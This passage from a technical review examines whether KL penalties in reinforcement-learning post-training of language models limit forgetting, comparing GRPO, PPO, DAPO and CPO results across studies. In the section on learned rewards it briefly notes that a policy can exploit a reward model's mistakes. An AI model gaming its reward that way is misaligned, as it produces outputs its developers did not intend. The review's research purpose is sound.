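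They compared standard methods with their own weight-protecting method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO). It builds on GSPO, a relative of GRPO that works with the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Method | Average just after each task (%) | Average at the end (%) | Loss (points) | Navigation just after training (%) | Navigation at the end (%) |
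|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 | 46.14 | 15.26 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 | 53.86 | 32.72 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 | 85.85 | 43.20 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 | 83.64 | 73.71 |

More than half of the total drop in GRPO's scores came from the navigation task, but the model also lost between 5 and 10 points on each of the other three earlier tasks.

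Luo and colleagues' scores are more favorable to the current-task penalty than their conclusion that it fails to reduce forgetting and makes the model learn less. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut forgetting from 10.9 points to 6.5 with little effect on learning. In the 2-billion-parameter model, forgetting fell from 11.6 points to 6.5, but the model had less to forget because it had learned about 7 points less on average. It finished 2 points below the model trained without a penalty.

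After each task, CPO adds to its protected set the 2.5% of weights that moved most in each part of the network (10% in the smallest model). Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final average of 56.15%, hardly better than GSPO's, so the benefit evidently came from protecting those particular weights.

The team also found that the forward KL on prompts from earlier tasks was substantially lower with CPO than with GSPO, especially in the later stages, which is consistent with their argument. However, CPO does not preserve every skill. On 11 outside benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 59.5 to 64.3, but its score on RealworldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2 to 49.4.

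These experiments do not establish that large losses occur at small KL. Luo and colleagues report β for the penalised GRPO runs but not the KL reached on the current task. The policies may have moved far on those prompts too, since the learning rate was 50 times that of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 run.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), a study outside reinforcement learning, shows more directly that measuring drift on the wrong inputs can mislead. It compared two LoRA methods with an n-gram memory, which presumably changes little on text without the stored word sequences. In one experiment, the memory method's internal representations drifted by only 6.1% on generic inputs, against 30.3% and 50.5% for the LoRA methods, yet it forgot more than the LoRA method with 30.3% drift. In another, drift on each old task's own inputs tracked forgetting, with a rank correlation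 of 0.85 across 18 combinations of task and method. The paper measures changes in representations instead of KL, but the choice of inputs matters in the same way.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on a new task predicts forgetting. Luo and colleagues appear to contradict this, partly because they misread it. They credit Shenfeld and colleagues with the view that GRPO's KL penalty explains its resistance to forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues ran GRPO with no penalty, and their claim is about prediction. When many runs learn the same task from the same starting model, those that move further from it on that task may also tend to move further on other tasks, so KL on the new task can be used to predict forgetting.

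A KL penalty directly constrains the KL being measured. The policy can satisfy the penalty by staying close to the reference policy on the new task's prompts while drifting on others, which may weaken the correlation between measured KL and benchmark scores. Both findings can be true, but testing how well measured KL predicts benchmark scores under a penalty would require recording KL on new and old prompts in the same runs.

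If old prompts are available, a modest sample may be enough to apply the KL penalty where it is needed. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* stores 512 mathematics prompts for use during chat training. In its tuning runs, the best β was 1 for forward KL and 0.001 for reverse KL, so β is a poor measure of distance from the reference policy even on the same stored prompts.

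### Lost skill or changed format

A model's score can fall without the model losing a skill. Luo and colleagues tested the original 4-billion-parameter model with two kinds of prompt, one asking for only the answer and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. Changing the prompt lowered its puzzle score from 36.0% to 24.8% and raised its navigation score from 3.3% to 20.8%, with no change to the weights.

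Training can shift the same habits while adding little KL. If a model skips its reasoning in one response out of ten, and training raises that to one in two without changing anything else, the reverse KL is only about 0.5 nats per response. Such changes may also come early. Phan and colleagues found that the reward for correct formatting levelled off after about 50 steps, while accuracy on reasoning problems continued to fluctuate.

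The simplest check is to read the failed responses and count those with no answer that the scoring program can extract. In *Third Eye* (2026), a further round of training raised their share on GSM8K from 4.5% to 10.2% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 4.7% to 15.1% for SmolLM3 3B. Some of these responses may have contained the right number in the wrong form, and others no solution at all. Rescoring them by hand or with a more tolerant program would separate the two. When Lambert and colleagues began accepting MATH answers in any of three formats for Tülu 3, scores sometimes rose by as much as 10 points.

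However, format and skill are not always separable. The Tülu 3 models had learned to write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and did so even on a test that didn't call for it. This caused errors in the program that extracted the answers and often interfered with the models' intermediate reasoning, so a better program would have recovered only part of the lost score.

Evaluations should count truncated responses and refusals separately from other wrong answers. A model that reasons at greater length may reach the token limit before it answers, in which case raising the limit should restore the score. Most knowledge tests count a refusal as wrong, even if the model could have answered correctly. On XSTest, separate scores for safe and unsafe requests would show whether the model had become too cautious or too compliant.

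If these counts don't explain the fall, few-shot prompts can help identify the cause, since a loss that appears only without worked examples probably reflects a change in how the model reads the task. But examples can also lower scores. On a set of mathematics questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.2% with worked examples adapted from tests of pretrained models, and 54.7% with written instructions that asked for reasoning. It is therefore safest to use both kinds of prompt when testing the models before and after training.

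Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed answers, so the model doesn't have to write its own. If the trained model still ranks the right answer first, it has probably kept the knowledge and changed how it responds. The ranking is more informative than the probability of the right answer alone, which can fall just because the model now assigns more probability to different wording. Likelihood scoring works well for multiple-choice questions but less well for long proofs or programs, where a model may rank a good solution first but be unable to produce it.

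The last check is to retrain the model briefly on a few examples and see how fast the score recovers. If a few dozen updates restore a skill that originally took much longer to learn, most of the skill was probably still there after RLHF. The examples should teach the answer format without revealing test content, and the model from before RLHF should get the same retraining. Otherwise, the recovery could be new learning that would have raised either model's score.

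## Is the KL penalty what keeps the loss small?

A policy can stay close to its reference without a KL penalty. Training on its own responses, taking small steps, changing only a few weights and stopping early can all help. If these account for most of the skill a model keeps, β is a poor predictor of how much it will lose, and developers can drop the penalty with little effect on retained skill. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their GRPO runs, and the models forgot little.

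The penalty should matter least early in training. The gradient of KL is zero at the reference policy, so a policy that starts there isn't affected by the penalty until it has moved some way. At a β of 0.01, the penalty for a policy 5 nats from its reference is 0.05, while the reward for a right answer is typically 1. A short run at a low learning rate may end before the penalty has had much effect.

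The obvious test is to train the same model with and without the penalty and record its KL and benchmark scores each time. Several groups have compared the scores, mostly for models trained with rewards that a program can check, but few report the KL.

### Training on the model's own responses

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues trained two Llama and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown. They tested each model on the other two tasks, on MATH and on two sets of safety prompts. SFT used correct responses written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and GRPO used a checkable reward and a β of 0.05. They also tried REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient algorithm that doesn't compare each response with others to the same prompt.

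The table gives the gain on the trained task followed by the average loss on the other tests, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and method | MMLU | Countdown | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
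| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

SFT lost more in every case. When the team repeated the GRPO runs with β set to zero, the trade-off between gain and loss was similar for all four models, except when the Llama models trained on IFEval. They conclude that the KL penalty does not explain why reinforcement learning is resistant to forgetting.

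Llama's IFEval runs are an important exception because GRPO forgot most in them, even with the penalty. The other runs had hardly any loss for a penalty to prevent. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO can preserve skills without a penalty on these tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that a penalty wouldn't help in a run that does forget. The published KL values cover only the penalised runs, so we don't know how much further the policies moved without the penalty.

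A low learning rate doesn't seem to explain the result either. Chen and colleagues list one learning rate for each model, with no separate value for GRPO. Cutting the rate tenfold for SFT on the model's own responses reduced forgetting, but the model improved less on the trained task than it did at the higher rate, even after ten epochs instead of two.

Fresh data made a larger difference. SFT on responses written by the starting model caused severe forgetting. When Qwen wrote new responses at the start of each epoch, SFT matched or beat ordinary SFT's accuracy on the trained task, with mild forgetting or none. This method has no KL penalty, so it is perhaps the paper's best evidence that on-policy data can limit forgetting without one. SFT on the responses from a finished GRPO run also forgot less than ordinary SFT.

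The pattern extends to chat. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. The fall to zero probably means the SFT model had begun to treat every request as an arithmetic puzzle, which would be a change in behavior more than a loss of knowledge.

### Why on-policy data might help

Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with bell curves. SFT minimises the forward KL from an ideal policy to the model, while RL with a penalty minimises the reverse KL from the model to the ideal policy. Both measure how far the model is from the ideal policy, not from the reference. Minimising reverse KL tends to concentrate the model on one peak of the target distribution at the expense of the others, so one might expect RL to forget more than SFT.

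Their ideal distribution has an old peak with 75% of the probability, which stands for earlier skills, and a new peak with 25%. A model with only one peak must leave the old position to reach the new one, and here RL forgets slightly more than forward KL. By the time the model's overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one has fallen by 0.70 under RL and 0.64 under forward KL. A model that starts with two peaks can move one to the new position and leave the other in place. Reverse KL does roughly this, while forward KL takes probability from the old peak and reduces the model's overlap with that peak by 0.12. When the team moved the new peak further away, RL began to forget too.

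The example shows that RL can preserve old behaviour, though language models have far more than two peaks. The equivalence with reverse KL also requires a penalty, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 10*. When β is zero, every policy that always succeeds scores equally well, so the objective doesn't favour the one closest to the starting policy. Any preference for nearby solutions then has to come from training on the model's own samples.

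In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the small loss to the way RL updates the model. GRPO scores each response against the average for its group, so a prompt produces no update if all its responses earn the same reward. SFT pushes the model towards the given answer even if the model already knows it or has no chance of producing it. They argue that RL therefore makes fewer arbitrary changes to the weights than SFT.

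Chen and colleagues treat their REINFORCE results as evidence against this account, but the results are partly consistent with it. Their REINFORCE uses a reward of 1 or 0 and doesn't subtract a group average, so wrong responses contribute nothing to the update. It therefore skips prompts that the model never gets right, as GRPO does, but it still updates on prompts that the model always gets right, which GRPO does not. REINFORCE also learned much less than GRPO on Countdown, so its small losses there are less impressive than they look.

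Lai and colleagues' filtering experiment doesn't support their argument. They removed the training examples that the model failed on every attempt, which on their account contribute little except noise, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5. Some of those examples would presumably have become useful as the model improved.

### The same training without the penalty

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on seven sets of questions with checkable rewards, one set after another. By the end, the SFT model had lost an average of 10.4 points from its best score on each task, and the GRPO model had lost 2.3. Some of this difference may come from the settings, since SFT used a learning rate ten times as high and much smaller batches. Lai and colleagues found a similar difference in a text model trained on school mathematics and then on medical exam questions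 (10.4 points for SFT and 1.8 for GRPO).

Removing GRPO's penalty, which had a β of 0.01, barely changed the final average on the seven tasks, from 60.0% to 59.5%. On three general benchmarks that had not been part of training, the results were less even. MMMU and MMLU-Pro contain exam questions, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. The team ran each with and without a request to reason first:

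| Test and prompt | Before training | GRPO, β = 0.01 | GRPO, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, reasoning | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU, direct | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE, reasoning | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, direct | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

With the penalty, all six scores rose, by an average of 1.9 points. Without it, the average fell by 1.1 points, almost entirely because of a drop on POPE with reasoning. The same weights scored 87.6% on POPE when the model answered directly, so it could still recognise the objects, but it made more mistakes when it reasoned first. Even so, a user who relied on reasoning would have noticed the drop.

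The unpenalised run was also unstable. On the last three tasks, the team restarted training from earlier checkpoints several times before it converged, so the table describes the attempts that worked. Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly steadies training. This is reasonable for the seven tasks, but the general benchmarks suggest that the penalty also helped preserve general performance.

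Luo and colleagues' results on a sequence of five tasks suggest the same thing. Their unpenalised models forgot far more than Lai and colleagues' did, and adding the penalty clearly reduced forgetting. However, the two studies also used different models, tasks and penalty strengths.

### Low-rank updates with a learned reward

The experiments so far provide little evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which a policy can exploit the mistakes of a learned reward model. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) ran an early test of the penalty in that setting in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation...*, a study of RLHF with LoRA. They trained LLaMA 7B by PPO against a reward model built from human preferences. They used LoRA on the model's attention layers, which left 99.8% of the parameters frozen.

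The SFT model won 37.0% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with other language models as judges. LoRA training with the standard penalty (β of 0.02) raised the win rate to 46.7%, and LoRA training without a penalty raised it to 48.2%. The penalty therefore wasn't needed for a good win rate, although it did keep the policy closer to the reference. By step 180, the policy trained without it had about six times the KL of the one trained with it.

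Win rates in all these runs peaked between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats over a 200-token response, and then dropped sharply. Sun and colleagues reported results from step 100, before most of the decline. Stopping early kept the loss small here in place of the penalty, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty affected true reward in the same way as a shorter run.

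They also asked the models for short biographies and checked the share of factual claims that a reference source supported:

| Model | Supported claims | Claims per biography | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| PPO, all weights, with penalty | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| PPO, LoRA, with KL penalty | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
| PPO, LoRA, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 38.2% | 30.7 | 199 |
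| PPO, LoRA, no penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

Full PPO training with a KL penalty lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, while LoRA without one lowered it by 1.3. If the penalty were the main protection against this loss, we would expect the reverse. Writing longer biographies may have lowered the fully trained model's accuracy, since a model that keeps writing eventually runs out of facts it knows. But LoRA without a penalty made almost as many claims and got more of them right.

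Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they took the fully trained model from another group, which used its own training schedule, and that they lacked the hardware to train all the weights without a penalty. The experiment supports dropping the penalty when using LoRA on this task, but it doesn't show what would happen without LoRA. Biographies also cover only one kind of knowledge.

### Runs that fail without a penalty

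Results with learned reward models give more reason for caution. InstructGPT, Lin and colleagues' PPO runs and Tülu 2.5 all did worse when β was too low. Anthropic's larger models did well with almost no KL penalty, but they benefited from a large reward model.

Lambert says the KL penalty now plays a smaller part in training partly because checkable rewards leave less to exploit. Runs can still fail without the penalty. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model learned to write database queries with no KL penalty (β = 0). Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, dropped from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps. The model soon produced nearly the same queries each time, which left it little to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off early.

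The researchers prevented this with a temporary penalty, setting β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps and 0.001 for the next 40, then removing it. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept improving well beyond the point where the other run had stalled.

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) reports a larger effect in a toy problem. A tiny transformer had to transform a sequence of seven symbols and earned a reward only if the whole output was right. GRPO with a KL penalty ended with errors in 14.5% of sequences, compared with 66.6% without the penalty. On sequences of nine or more symbols, GRPO without the penalty learned nothing useful.

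These failures are on the task being trained. Kaddour's transformer presumably had no earlier skills to lose, and the entropy curves from *ReToolSQL* don't show whether the model got worse at anything besides writing queries. A penalty can be worth having because it keeps a run from collapsing, even if on-policy data does the most to preserve old skills. A collapsed model will usually do badly on other benchmarks too, so the two benefits are hard to separate in practice.

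### How recent recipes set the penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO, has no KL term in its objective, and *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in leaving it out. DAPO still limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability relative to the policy that generated the samples. But that policy is a recent version of the model, so many small changes can still add up to a large distance from the original.

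DAPO also discards prompts for which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Under Lai and colleagues' explanation, these prompts would contribute nothing useful, so discarding them keeps the updates selective and should limit forgetting. Dropping the KL penalty should have the opposite effect, because it removes an explicit limit on the policy's distance from the reference.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) explains why one team set β to zero. The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a β of 0.001. In a second stage with the same β, the KL from the reference policy fell rapidly towards zero because the penalty was pulling the model back to that policy. The team therefore trained all its released models without the penalty.

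Anthropic had found that the same coefficient of 0.001 did almost nothing. Skywork applied its penalty to each token in the loss and Anthropic applied its penalty to the reward, so the two coefficients aren't equivalent. Even within Skywork's run, one value of β first let the policy move away from the reference and then pulled it back. One possible reason is that as a model solves more of its problems, more groups of answers earn identical rewards and produce no update from the reward, which leaves less to counter the penalty.

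A developer can keep the penalty but remove its pull toward the original model by resetting the reference policy to the current model between stages. Each reset returns the measured KL to zero. After several resets, a measured KL of 2 nats no longer limits how far the policy can be from the original model, so anyone studying forgetting should save the original model and measure KL from it.

Agents that work in many steps have had a different problem, which is that their training can collapse. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with β at zero and a checkable reward. Runs often collapsed after about 300 training steps. Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, more attempts per prompt and more reliable computing infrastructure all helped. The infrastructure alone could make the difference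 between a run failing at step 300 and continuing smoothly to step 1,000.

Lambert, who worked on the project, reports in his lecture that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the team left it out. The danger in these runs came mostly from differences between the model that generates the responses and the model being trained, which often run on separate software and can be several updates apart. The recipe masks tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two. This limits drift from the recent sampling policy but not from the reference. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models also train without a KL penalty and use related methods.

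The 9-billion-parameter Tmax model improved on two kinds of task outside its training set. Its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on AIME problems. The model could use a terminal on both, as it had in training, so these results don't show whether it kept less related skills. Olmo 3's training without a KL penalty is broader evidence because it raised most of a wider set of scores.

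### Changing the direction of the penalty

A reverse KL penalty is small when the model stops producing some of its old answers. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore tried forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each policy with the average of the two. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries with a verifiable reward, then tested it on BIRD (the training task), Spider (queries for other databases) and six sets of math problems.

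Some scores below are Pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts, so they measure how many problems the model can solve rather than its usual accuracy. The mathematics column averages scores with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | BIRD, one attempt | Spider, one attempt | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics, Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
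| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Spider, no method did worse than the original model with one attempt. The losses appeared with 16 attempts, which suggests that training had narrowed the model's range of answers. In mathematics, the reverse KL penalty did worse than no penalty, while the two alternatives preserved the original average. However, two of the six mathematics tests are small, and a ten-point difference on AIME 2024 represents three problems.

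Reverse KL was not harmful everywhere. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, the average Pass@k rose from 65.4 to 67.7 with plain GRPO, 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon.

Li and colleagues changed which prompts the penalty covered as well as the divergence, so the better results can't be credited to the choice of divergence alone. They had the original model attempt each training prompt eight times. They then applied only the new penalty to prompts that Llama solved at least six times, and only the reward to the rest. The penalty also used correct answers from the original model. For forward KL, this amounts to ordinary next-word training on those answers, so the method resembles replay.

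Scores clearly depended on which prompts were penalised. With the Jensen–Shannon version, penalising only the 692 prompts that the original model had solved eight times out of eight gave a Spider Pass@16 of 87.2. Applying both the penalty and the reward to all 8,958 prompts raised this to 90.3, but accuracy on BIRD fell to 57.4%, below that of plain GRPO. A test that changed only the direction of KL, with the same prompts and realised distance, would show how much the direction contributes.

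In Sun and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the Jensen–Shannon penalty gave the best win rate, 49.8%, but slightly worse factual accuracy than the standard KL penalty. They estimated the Jensen–Shannon penalty from the trained policy's responses, whereas Li and colleagues used stored answers from the original model. Stored answers keep old behaviour in the training data even after the policy stops producing it.

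A shorter training run can also preserve some of the range of problems a model can solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By then, the model already solved most of the training prompts at least seven times out of eight.
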